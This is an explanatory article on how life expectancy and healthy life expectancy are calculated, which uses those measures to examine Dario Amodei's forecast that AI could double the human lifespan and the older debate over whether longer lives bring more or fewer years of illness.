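# AI forecasts of longer life and the evidence on years spent in illness

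## How years of life and years of illness are counted

Life expectancy is the average number of years a person would live if the death rates of a given year held for life. Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to raise it greatly, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has forecast a doubling of the human lifespan. Life expectancy counts years lived in good and bad health alike, so if AI does lengthen life, we would need another measure to tell whether the added years are healthy.

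Health statisticians have worked on the general form of that question since the 1960s. Their main tool is the health expectancy, which splits life expectancy into years in good health and years in poor health. *Health Expectancy Calculation by the Sullivan Method* (Jagger, Van Oyen and Robine, 2014) dates the idea to 1964 and the first worked figures to a US government report of 1971. Calculating a health expectancy requires data on deaths and illness at each age. Illness is harder to count than death because someone must first define it.

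### From one year's deaths to a life expectancy

A period life table uses the deaths in a single year to calculate life expectancy. Statisticians start with the number of people of each age alive in the middle of the year and the number who died at that age during the year. In an example from Jagger and colleagues, about 41,400 Belgian women were 80 years old in mid-2004 and 2,049 women of that age died that year, a death rate of 0.0495. The chance that a woman who reaches 80 will die before she turns 81 is slightly lower, 0.0483, because the mid-year count leaves out women who had already died that year.

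The statisticians then apply each age's chance of death in turn to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborn girls. In the Belgian table, 65,741 of them reach 80 and 62,566 reach 81. The average of those two numbers, about 64,154, is the number of person-years the group lives at age 80. A person-year is one person alive for one year. Adding up the person-years at every age gives 8,141,517, and dividing by 100,000 gives a life expectancy at birth of 81.4 years.

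The imaginary 100,000 face the death rates of 2004 throughout their lives, which no real girl does. At five they have the death rate of five-year-olds in 2004, and at 80 they have the rate of women who were 80 in 2004 and grew up between the wars. A Belgian girl born in 2004 will turn 80 in 2084, with whatever medicine exists by then.

A cohort life table is meant to allow for this. For people born in one year, it uses the death rate for age 65 in the year they turn 65, the rate for age 66 a year later, and so on, with projected rates for future years. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes both period and cohort life expectancies. For girls born in the UK in 2024, the period figure is 83.3 years and the cohort figure is 90.2. For boys, the figures are 79.4 and 86.9.

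The difference of about seven years comes from an assumption about the future. In its main projection the office has death rates up to age 90 falling by 1.1% a year in the long run. With 1.9% a year the girls' figure becomes 94.0, and with 0.5% it becomes 87.1. The past gives some reason to expect a gap of this kind. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the Office for National Statistics puts cohort life expectancy around 8 to 10 years above the period figure for the same birth year, so anyone who read the 1950 period figure as a forecast for babies born in 1950 would have been wrong by about that much. (Many of those people are still alive, so their cohort figures are part projection too.)

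Period life expectancy therefore leaves out all future medicine, including any made by AI. Today's 83.3 years is no evidence against a forecast of much longer lives, because the forecast concerns death rates that nobody has yet observed. Period life expectancy can also rise before people actually live longer. If a new treatment cut death rates at every age in 2035, the figure for that year would jump decades before most people had lived any of the extra years.

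Measures of healthy life usually carry the same restriction, because statisticians also calculate them on a period basis. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, says its figures give the healthy years a person can expect only if current rates of ill health stay the same throughout that person's life.

### The Sullivan method

The share of people who are ill each year is a misleading measure of health in an ageing population, because it can rise even when illness becomes less common at every age. *A comparison of health expectancies over two decades in England* (Jagger, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with real population figures for women in 1991 and 2011 and invented rates of illness. The invented rates were 20% lower at every age in 2011, but the overall share of women who were ill still rose from 9.3% to 9.7%, because more women had survived to the ages at which illness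 is common. A health expectancy calculated from the same rates reflects the improvement, with a gain of 3.2 healthy years at age 65.

The usual way to calculate one is the Sullivan method, after the author of the 1971 report. It has four steps:

1. Take from the period life table the person-years that the imaginary group lives in each age band.
2. Take from a survey of the same period the share of people in each age band who are in good health, however the survey defines that.
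3. Multiply the two, which gives the healthy person-years in each band.
4. Add up the healthy person-years and divide by the number of people the table started with.

Healthy life expectancy at birth is Σ(1 − πᵢ)Lᵢ / l₀, where Lᵢ is the number of person-years lived in age band i, πᵢ is the share of people in that band who are in poor health, and l₀ is the number of newborns the calculation starts with, here 100,000.

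Belgian figures provide an example. In a 2004 national health survey, interviewers asked people whether a long-standing illness, condition or handicap restricted their daily activities. Anyone who answered "all the time" or "now and then" counted as disabled. The table below merges Jagger and colleagues' nineteen age bands into four and divides every figure by 100,000 to give averages per woman.

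| Age band | Years lived | Share without disability | Years without disability | Years with disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 39.7 | 91.9% | 36.4 | 3.2 |
| 40–64 | 23.8 | 79.9% | 19.1 | 4.8 |
| 65–79 | 12.2 | 66.1% | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| 80 and over | 5.7 | 52.9% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Whole life | 81.4 | 81.8% | 66.6 | 14.8 |

In the bottom band, for example, 5.7 years times 0.529 gives 3.0 years without disability. The column adds up to 66.6 disability-free years in a life of 81.4 years. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

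The last age band contributes only 5.7 years because the average includes all the women who die before 80. A woman who reaches old age can therefore expect more years than the table's figures. Adding up the healthy years from 65 onwards (11.1 before rounding) and dividing by the share of women who live to 65 (90%) gives a 65-year-old woman 12.3 disability-free years out of a remaining 19.9.

The method caught on largely because the data are easy to get. Most countries already have life tables, and an ordinary one-off survey can supply the health shares. These surveys are often small, though. In the Belgian one, 29.8% of women in one midlife age band were disabled, compared with 16.1% in an adjacent band, a difference probably due more to sampling than to any real difference in health. The Belgian survey also left out people in institutions such as nursing homes, so the true share of women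 over 80 with a disability was probably higher than the table shows.

A further problem matters more for forecasts of rapid medical progress. A Sullivan calculation combines the current year's death rates with illness that has built up over decades. If a new treatment halved the rate at which people become disabled, most of the disabled 75-year-olds in the next year's survey would still have become disabled before the treatment existed. The share of people recorded as disabled would barely change, so the Sullivan figure would understate the healthy years a young person could then expect. If people started becoming disabled at younger ages, the figure would overstate those years. Jagger and colleagues accept this and regard the result in such cases as a description of the population's present health rather than a prediction for any individual.

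Researchers can avoid the lag by following the same people for years and recording how often they fall ill, recover and die. This multistate method needs much more data than Sullivan's and gives similar results as long as those rates change smoothly, which they would not do in a sudden medical revolution. *The cross-sectional average length of healthy life (HCAL)* (Sauerberg, Guillot and Luy, 2020) proposes another way to avoid the lag, a measure that draws on the past health and mortality of each generation now alive.

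### Three definitions of a healthy year

The Sullivan method works with any definition of good health, and three are in wide use.

**Disability-free life expectancy** is the average number of years lived without a stated limitation in daily activities. Calculating it requires a survey of what people can do, and the questions vary. Eurostat uses a single question, which asks whether a health problem has limited people in the things they usually do for at least the past six months and, if so, whether severely or not (Rechel, Jagger and McKee, 2020, *Living longer, but in better or worse health?*). The English study by Jagger and colleagues measured disability in more detail. People had a moderate or severe disability if they needed another person's help to do at least one of five things: get in and out of a chair, put on shoes and socks, cook a hot meal, get around outside, and take a bath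 or an all-over wash. People who could manage all five but needed help with heavy housework or carrying heavy shopping had a mild disability.

A person could easily be disabled by one of these definitions and not by the other. Someone with a bad back who gardens less than before might report a limitation to Eurostat's interviewers but have none by the English list. For this reason, the guide to the Sullivan method warns against comparing countries or years whose surveys worded the question differently, or asked it by telephone in one case and face to face in the other.

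**Self-rated healthy life expectancy** is the average number of years in which people would describe their own health as good. It relies on one question about general health. In the UK version, people rate their health on a five-point scale from "very good" to "very bad", and the Office for National Statistics counts the top two answers as good health. Its figures for 2022 to 2024 are 60.7 years for males and 60.9 for females, which is 77% and 73% of life. The wording matters here too. In the English study, people were asked to rate their health "for someone of your age", which prompts a woman of 85 to compare herself with other 85-year-olds. Answers may also drift over time without any change in people's bodies, because people's expectations of health change, as Spiers, Kunonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trends in health expectancies*.

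The names are a nuisance. Eurostat publishes its disability-free figure as "healthy life years" and its self-rated figure as "healthy life expectancy".

**Health-adjusted life expectancy** (HALE) is the measure used in the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide estimation project led from the University of Washington. HALE discounts each year by the severity of the ill health in it, whereas the other two measures count each year as either healthy or not. To calculate HALE, researchers need to know how common each of several hundred conditions is at each age and how severe it is.

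The second requirement calls for disability weights, which range from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death) and come from surveys of the general public. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, one of the many papers that use the weights, describes the procedure. Respondents in nine countries and on an open website read pairs of descriptions in everyday language, each 35 words or fewer, and said which of the two people described was healthier. Researchers then used further questions, about the relative value of saving lives and preventing disease, to place the answers on the scale from 0 to 1.

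A later European survey, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, produced weights such as 0.011 for mild hearing impairment, 0.149 for moderate diarrhoea and 0.588 for the terminal phase of cancer. A year with moderate diarrhoea therefore counts as 0.851 of a healthy year, and about 53 years of mild hearing loss count as the same loss of health as one year of terminal cancer. The European weights mostly agree with those from the 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, with 141 of 172 falling within its margins of uncertainty. One exception is HIV with symptoms but before AIDS, for which the global weight was 0.186 and the European one 0.351, so the same patients would lose nearly twice as much healthy life under the European weights.

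A 72-year-old man might wear a hearing aid, need help with heavy shopping because of a bad knee, and say that his health is good. A year of his life would count as healthy on the self-rated measure and as unhealthy, though only mildly, under the English definition of disability. Under HALE, it would count as most of a healthy year, with small deductions for his hearing and his knee.

The morbidity gap is life expectancy minus healthy life expectancy, which gives the average number of years lived with illness or disability. In *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases*, Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) calculate the gap from HALE. They estimate that global life expectancy in 2023 was 73.8 years and HALE was 63.1, leaving a gap of 10.7 years, or 14.5% of life.

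Those 10.7 years are a sum of fractions of years, not calendar years of sickness, so ten years at a weight of 0.1 add one year to the gap. A gap based on self-rated health counts whole years and comes out larger. It is about 22 years for UK women on the figures above, while Hay and colleagues' weighted gap is 12.7 years for both sexes across all high-income countries. The populations are not the same, but most of the difference probably comes from the counting method.

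### Compression and expansion

Absolute compression is a fall in the number of years lived in poor health. Relative compression is a fall in the share of life lived in poor health. When people live longer, this share can fall even if the number of years in poor health rises. Absolute expansion is a rise in the number of years, and relative expansion is a rise in the share.

The number of years a person spends ill can rise even as the share of life spent ill falls. Rechel and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a person who falls ill at 60 and dies at 70 with a later case in which illness starts at 69 and death comes at 80. The years of illness rise from 10 to 11, but their share of the lifespan falls from about 14.3% to 13.8%.

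| | Illness begins | Death | Years ill | Share of life ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 70 | 10 | 14.3% |
| After | 69 | 80 | 11 | 13.8% |

The number of years in illness has risen by one, which is an absolute expansion, but the share of life spent in illness has fallen, which is a relative compression. For a life of 80 years, both happen when illness begins between the ages of about 68 years and 7 months and 70 years. If illness begins later than this, the number and the share both fall, and if it begins earlier, both rise.

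Researchers can therefore report opposite findings from the same figures. Spiers and colleagues, who reviewed studies from rich countries, call it expansion whenever healthy years grow by less than life expectancy. In the example, life grows by ten years and healthy life by nine, which Spiers and colleagues would call expansion and Rechel and colleagues call relative compression.

We can't tell from either word whether the change is welcome. The person in the example gets nine more healthy years and one more year of illness, and most people would presumably take that. A health service still has to plan for the extra year of illness, and for more patients if longer lives also mean more old people alive at one time.

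### Who is ill, and when

The Sullivan method counts disability at whatever age it occurs. Diagrams of compression usually show a healthy life with a single block of illness at the end, but real lives do not follow that pattern very closely. In the Belgian example, 8.0 of the 14.8 years with disability fall before the age of 65, and 3.2 fall before 40. Disability is much more common among the old, but people live far more of their years before 65 than after. Many of the conditions that reduce HALE most can also start early. Hay and colleagues list low back pain, depression and anxiety among the main contributors to the global gap, along with age-related hearing loss and falls.

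The average also doesn't show how illness is distributed. If 100 people all live to 80 and each is disabled for the last eight years, they have 800 years of disability in total. If instead ten of them are disabled from birth and the other ninety never are, the total is still 800. Disability-free life expectancy is 72 years in both cases, although in the second everyone has either 80 years without disability or none.

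Real populations lie somewhere in between, and health varies with income and education. Rechel and colleagues cite European surveys in which people over 60 with low incomes had more trouble with daily activities than those with high incomes, and people over 50 with less education were frailer than those with more. A national figure can improve because the well-off stay healthy for longer, even if the health of the poor does not change.

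A one-off survey counts a person who has been disabled for twenty years the same as one who broke a hip last winter and will be walking again by summer, because both are disabled on the day of the interview. A treatment that spared a few people decades of disability could therefore raise disability-free life expectancy by the same amount as one that spared far more people a few months each.

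## The forecast that AI will double the human lifespan

The forecast of a doubled lifespan comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Dario Amodei published in October 2024. It describes what AI could do for the world within 5 to 10 years of reaching a certain level of ability, if everything goes right. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and says that all of them could easily be wrong. The doubled lifespan is the last of seven predictions about health and takes up one paragraph. Most of the support for it comes from a longer argument about how fast biology can advance.

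### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei calls the AI he has in mind "powerful AI". *Dario Amodei's Vision* (Losey, 2024) quotes his definition, which describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use any tool available to a person working at a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he counts his 5 to 10 years from then.

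Amodei doesn't expect AI to transform medicine immediately. He thinks that slow physical processes, a shortage of clean data, the complexity of living things and the regulation of human trials will all hold it back. More intelligence does little to help a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow. Animal experiments can take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

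Within those limits, Amodei thinks AI could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as fast. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that a lack of talent holds them back, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many copies of an AI could work on them in parallel.

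Ten times the usual pace for 5 to 10 years would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because experiments take time and rarely work on the first attempt. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. He also expects clinical trials to go much faster for treatments that work very well.

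Amodei then lists what a century of progress might bring:

1. Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases.
2. The elimination of most cancer, with cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases.
3. Prevention and cures for genetic diseases.
4. Prevention of Alzheimer's disease.
5. Better treatment of most other ailments, including diabetes and heart disease.
6. "Biological freedom", meaning control over things like weight, fertility and appearance.
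7. A doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years.

On the fastest timeline Amodei considers, all of this would happen between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote.

### The case for 150

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes most of Amodei's passage on lifespan. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so he calls it "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again. He infers that humans are not at a theoretical limit, because certain drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks researchers would mainly need reliable biomarkers of ageing, which would show how fast a body is ageing without the wait for deaths.

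Amodei writes that once people live to 150, they may reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. Most people now alive could then live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

Two footnotes qualify the forecast. In one, Amodei says AI might double the lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing by then, because a 60-year-old treated successfully in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2125. In the other, he concedes that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases. He is still willing to extrapolate, because he thinks smooth trends in anything complex always come from adding up very different parts.

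The passage uses different measures of how long people or animals live. The rise from 40 to 75 is in life expectancy, the rat drugs affect maximum lifespan, and the prediction is about "human lifespan". The prediction makes most sense as a forecast that life expectancy will reach 150, since life expectancy is the number that Amodei doubles.

Amodei repeated the forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he called it the "grand vision" and said that it could come true in 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right". The premises of this version of the argument are that AI can do a century's work in biology in 5 to 10 years, and that biologists would have doubled the average lifespan within a century without AI. He stated the second premise as an "if" too. The title of a social media post about one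 of his interviews, *I would bet even odds*, puts the chance of a 150-year lifespan by 2037 at 50%.

### Healthy years in the essay

When Amodei introduces biology, he talks about "extending the healthy human lifespan", and five of his seven predictions are about preventing or treating disease. If they came true, people of every age would be ill much less often. In his prediction about lifespan, though, he gives a number only for the length of life and doesn't mention health.

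His remarks about public finances suggest that he expects people to be healthy in their extra years. He thinks AI would greatly ease the strain on Social Security and Medicare, the US programmes for pensions and health care in old age, because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change drastically. That change would help only if people in their eighties and nineties were well enough to work. If people lived to 150 but poor health still made them stop working at 65, both programmes would be under far more strain than they are now.

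Hay and colleagues estimate that the global morbidity gap is now 14.5% of life. If that share stayed the same in a life of 150 years, the gap would grow to about 22 years. If Amodei's predictions about disease also came true, the gap could shrink to almost nothing.

### Other forecasts of very long life

Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor, expects escape velocity by 2032, a date he repeated in June 2026. Escape velocity refers to the pace of progress, so it could be reached long before anyone turned 150. Peter Diamandis, another futurist, also expects AI to help reach it, and has advised people to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

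Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president in that headline, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2026. He predicted "real significant strides" in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months and said that "death becoming a choice" was possible. Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá 'tornar a morte uma escolha', prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he expects the second part to take longer, but he gave no date or number for it, so nobody could ever show it to be wrong.

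The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the largest number, an average of about 1,400 more years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that AI far more capable than people could restore everyone to the health of a young adult and keep them there. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year. If that chance never rose with age, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by the yearly chance. Bostrom uses 0.07%, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. Using 0.08% gives 1,250 years, and 0.05% gives 2,000.

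Lifespans would vary widely around the average. With a constant 0.07% chance of death each year, about 7% of people would die in the first century, half would be dead after about 990 years, and a tenth would still be alive after 3,200. Most deaths would come from accidents and other external causes, as they do among 20-year-olds now. Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years for a model, and the paper doesn't try to show that medicine can stop ageing. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could also reduce accidents and infections.

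Such numbers matter in arguments about how fast to build AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris says that one of the most common arguments from people racing towards superintelligence is that it will cure cancer. Bostrom makes a formal version of the argument. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, so if superintelligence gives survivors 1,400 years, launching it raises average remaining life as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If ageing remained untreated and survivors got only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The formula can also account for quality of life. If those 60 years were only half as good as life is now, they would be worth less than the 40 that people already have, and no risk would be acceptable. Bostrom's fuller models often favour developing the technology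 quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. His calculation leaves out future generations and treats a risk to everyone as equivalent to certain death for some. It would therefore approve of killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution* raises a different objection, that we don't need AI of this kind to cure cancer.

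### Where the rise from 40 to 75 came from

Amodei's main evidence for a lifespan of 150 years is the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century. Life expectancy is an average over everyone born, so childhood deaths lower it a lot. Suppose a quarter of newborns die at about age one and the rest live to 55 on average. Life expectancy is then about 41. If those infants also lived to 55 on average, life expectancy would rise to 55, even though adults would live no longer than before.

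Something like this happened in the twentieth century, though adults also lived longer. Death rates fell first among the young and later in middle and old age. Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and says only that the size of the change he forecasts has a precedent.

Rich countries can't repeat those gains, because few people there now die young. In the Belgian life table for 2004, 90% of women lived to 65, and those who did lived another 19.9 years on average. If no woman had died before 65, life expectancy would have been 84.9 years instead of 81.4, a gain of only 3.5 years.

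It also matters whether we measure the trend as a ratio or in years. Going from 40 to 75 adds 35 years, while going from 75 to 150 adds 75, more than twice as many. If AI compressed another century of gains like the last one into ten years, life expectancy in rich countries would rise from about 80 to about 115. Fifty years of such gains, the low end of Amodei's range, would raise it to about 98. Either increase would be extraordinary, but less than a doubling.

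Amodei's premise at Davos, that biologists would double the human lifespan in a century without AI, therefore needs evidence other than the trend. The animal evidence is more relevant because it at least concerns ageing. Turtles show that a vertebrate body can last 200 years, but not how to make a human body last that long. The drugs for rats are closer to a treatment, but a gain of 50% is only half of what doubling requires, and rats live much shorter lives than humans.

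### How far death rates would have to fall

Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat* describes the Gompertz law, under which a mammal's death rate grows exponentially with age after childhood. In humans, the rate doubles about every eight years, so a 68-year-old is about twice as likely to die within the year as a 60-year-old, and a 76-year-old is about four times as likely.

This rule lets us convert a cut in death rates into years of life. If medicine halved the death rate at every adult age, a 68-year-old would have the death rate that a 60-year-old has now. Everyone would face the risks of a person eight years younger, so people would live about eight years longer. A second halving would add another eight. In general, dividing all death rates by k adds about 8 × log₂(k) years.

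| Fall in death rates at every age | Death rates divided by | Years of life added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 35 |
| 99% | 100 | 53 |
| 99.8% | 430 | 70 |

Life expectancy in rich countries is about 80, so reaching 150 means adding 70 years. At 8 years per halving, that takes 8.75 halvings, or a reduction by a factor of about 430 (2^8.75).

A 430-fold cut in death rates is hard to imagine without a change in ageing itself. In the Belgian table, 80-year-old women died at a rate of 4.95% a year. The cut would lower that to about 0.012%, or one death a year among every 8,700 women. On Bostrom's figures, healthy people in their early twenties now die at four to seven times that rate. Their risk would also have to fall by a factor of 430, which medicine alone couldn't achieve because young adults die mostly from accidents and other external causes.

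The same arithmetic applies to the first part of Amodei's list. If cancer caused a quarter of deaths at every adult age, curing all of it would add just over three years to life expectancy, because the people cured would still face every other cause of death at their age. Amodei hopes to cut cancer deaths by 95%. Cutting deaths from all causes, including accidents, by the same proportion would add about 35 years and raise life expectancy to 115. Success on that scale would achieve about half the forecast increase, unless the treatments also slowed ageing.

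Slower ageing instead changes how fast the death rate climbs. If the death rate doubles every eight years, a woman whose rate is 4.95% at 80 had a rate of about 0.065% at 30. A 30-year-old whose death rate follows that pattern will live to about 80 on average. If her rate doubled every 16 years from then on, she would live to about 115. For her to live to 150, it would have to double about every 26 years, which means ageing at a little under a third of the present speed from the age of 30.

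Slowing ageing isn't enough for people who are already old. The 80-year-old Belgian women had just under nine years left on average. If their ageing had stopped completely, their death rate would have stayed at 4.95% a year and they would have had about 20 years left. A 60-year-old whose ageing stopped would have about 114 more years, because the death rate at 60 is much lower. For this reason Bostrom assumes rejuvenation, treatment that returns old people to a youthful state. Amodei's hope that most people now alive could live as long as they want would require something similar for many of them.

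The rule also determines how fast death rates must fall to reach escape velocity. A person's death rate rises by about 9% with each birthday, so to cancel the rise, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% a year indefinitely. The optimistic projection from Britain's Office for National Statistics has them falling by only 1.9% a year. Kurzweil's forecast therefore implies that within six years, death rates will be falling at least four times as fast as in that projection.

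None of this makes slower ageing impossible. Naked mole rats may be an exception to the Gompertz law, since their chance of dying doesn't seem to rise with age. In the book chapter *Extending maximal human lifespan*, the biologist Uri Alon models ageing as a build-up of damage, with "houses" that produce it and "trucks" that remove it. In this model, a treatment would have to slow the building of houses or make the trucks work faster to raise the maximum lifespan. Evolution has slowed the building of houses by a factor of about ten million between yeast and humans. Alon also suggests that humans, as the longest-lived primates, might already be close to their natural limit.

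### The slowdown since 1990

The best-known recent case against forecasts of very long lives comes from S. Jay Olshansky, who has studied life expectancy for decades. In 1990 he and his colleagues predicted that gains in life expectancy would start to slow early in the twenty-first century (TIME, 2024). Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024) checked that prediction in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, using national death records from 1990 to 2019 for ten places. Eight were the countries where people live longest: Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Italy and France. The other two were the United States and Hong Kong.

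Olshansky and colleagues use "radical life extension" to mean gains in life expectancy of about three years per decade, roughly the pace at which rich countries gained 30 years over the twentieth century. They found that gains had slowed since 1990, and that only South Korea and Hong Kong had had a period of radical extension, which didn't last. They concluded that such gains are implausible in this century unless medicine can slow biological ageing. They estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary of their paper.

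The eight-year rule helps explain the slowdown. Once few people die young, a gain of three years per decade requires death rates at every adult age to fall by a further 23% or so each decade. The British office's main assumption is that death rates will fall by 1.1% a year, which would add only about 1.3 years per decade. Amodei forecasts a gain of about 70 years in a decade or less.

Olshansky and colleagues also found that people's ages at death had moved closer together. William Mair, a biologist interviewed for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), said that average life expectancy rose over the period while the maximum lifespan stayed the same. One interpretation, published on the website Peter Attia MD, is that more people are approaching a limit that hasn't moved.

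The flat maximum is a serious problem for Amodei's argument from trends. He can extrapolate the rise in life expectancy, but much of that rise came from fewer people dying early. Maximum lifespan is a better guide to whether people are ageing more slowly, and it had no upward trend in these countries over those three decades, so making the trend ten times faster would add nothing. But the data can't show that the limit is permanent. Nobody had a treatment that slowed human ageing between 1990 and 2019, so the maximum would have stayed where it was whether or not such a treatment is possible.

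Supporters of life extension have replied along these lines. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, from the longevity news site Lifespan.io, opened by saying the study suggests that radical life extension is "all but impossible in this century". This overstates the paper's conclusion, which allows for an exception if medicine slows ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* bases its argument on that exception. It argues that treating age-related diseases one at a time brought only marginal gains, and that treating ageing itself, as researchers are now trying to do, ought to achieve more over several decades. The article admits that no such therapy is yet in widespread use and that nobody knows how well the first ones will work.

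The reply has merit, because what older medicine achieved doesn't rule out a new kind of treatment. But the reply also undermines Amodei's argument. If treating ageing is a break with the past, the rise from 40 to 75 is no evidence that it will succeed, and a life expectancy of 150 isn't "on trend". Olshansky and his critics agree that very long lives would require slower ageing, but they disagree about how likely that is, and death records provide little evidence either way.

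Alex Zhavoronkov, who works on both AI and ageing, rejects the idea that AI has brought a doubling of lifespans close. He is the founder and co-chief executive of Insilico, a company that uses AI to discover drugs. In *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, Wall Street Journal, September 2026), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that in 150 years of drug discovery, no drug had been clinically proven to extend life.

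Taken literally, that last claim is too strong, since Amodei notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months to patients' lives. Zhavoronkov presumably means that no drug has been shown to make healthy people live longer, as a drug would have to do to double the human lifespan. His scepticism is somewhat more credible because it runs against his commercial interest. Insilico has a lung drug in trials that he hopes will also act against ageing, and he would benefit if investors believed that very long lives were near.

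He hopes for something smaller. He told the newspaper that, in the most optimistic case, medicine could turn back a person's biological clock to some extent within the next decade or so. Two days later, *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the company's leadership hopes to stop ageing altogether. Stopping ageing would have meant about 11 extra years for the 80-year-old women in the Belgian table.

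## Three predictions about illness in longer lives

Amodei's forecast includes a figure for lifespan but not for years spent ill. Between 1977 and 1982, when American death rates were falling again after a pause in the early 1960s, doctors and demographers disagreed about how longer lives would affect illness. Ernest Gruenberg, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, expected longer lives to bring more years of illness, while James Fries, a doctor at Stanford University, expected fewer. Kenneth Manton, a demographer at Duke University, thought people would be ill for longer but less severely.

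### Gruenberg and Kramer: illness will last longer

Before the late 1930s, people with an incurable disease often died of something else, usually an infection such as pneumonia. New antibacterial drugs, the sulfonamides, then made pneumonia much less deadly. Gruenberg (1977), in *The Failures of Success*, points out that these drugs cured the infection but left the patient with the original disease. They also didn't prevent new cases of that disease. If the same number of people fall ill each year but live longer with the disease, more people will be ill at any one time.

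His clearest case is Down's syndrome. Most children born with it used to die of pneumonia before they were six. Gruenberg cites estimates that the share of ten-year-olds with the syndrome doubled between 1929 and 1949 and doubled again over the next decade. By the 1970s, half of those who reached age five lived into their fifties. Nobody had found a way to prevent the syndrome, so Gruenberg attributes the increase to longer survival.

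Gruenberg's evidence on old age comes from two surveys of a Swedish community of about 2,500 people. The 1947 survey found 24 people over 60 with senile dementia, and all of them had died by 1953. The 1957 survey found 48, five of whom were still alive ten years later. Gruenberg concludes that the average length of the illness had at least doubled. But the numbers are small, and different researchers carried out the two surveys. If the second survey included milder cases, it would have found more patients, and they would have lived longer, even if the disease hadn't changed.

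In 1980, the epidemiologist Morton Kramer similarly warned of a "pandemic of mental disorders and chronic disease" (quoted in Manton, 1982, *Changing Concepts of Morbidity and Mortality in the Elderly Population*). Kramer had studied patients in mental hospitals, who used to die at much higher rates than other people. He and a colleague showed that those rates had fallen. Doctors couldn't cure schizophrenia, so longer survival meant more people living with it.

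Gruenberg wanted research on prevention to come first, but he didn't want doctors to save fewer lives. His example of what such research could do was fluoride in drinking water, which had let millions of people keep teeth they would have lost, although dentists had become only slightly better at treating decay.

He also conceded that most of the added illness was mild, such as well-controlled diabetes, or memory loss in old people who still enjoyed their lives. Many of the people who were ill would otherwise have been dead. It is therefore hard to accept his conclusion that medicine's successes had, on balance, worsened people's health.

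Ebeling, Meyer and Modig (2020) explain in *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases* that deaths from heart disease and cancer have fallen in many countries partly because fewer people develop these diseases and partly because patients survive longer. Better survival has left a larger share of the population with a history of disease. Some of these survivors are presumably well, so a history of disease isn't a measure of disability.

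### Fries: illness will start later

Fries set out the opposite view in *Aging, natural death, and the compression of morbidity* (1980). The average length of life had risen from 47 to 73 years during the century, while the maximum lifespan hadn't changed. Deaths were therefore becoming concentrated in old age, and the survival curve (the share of a population still alive at each age) was becoming more rectangular. Fries calculated that the average could rise to at most about 85. Even people with no disease would die at around that age because their organs would wear out, which he called natural death.

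Chronic illness could start later if people changed how they lived. Fries concluded that people would then spend fewer years ill. For example, if a person still dies at about 85 but becomes ill at 75 instead of 70, they are ill for 10 years instead of 15.

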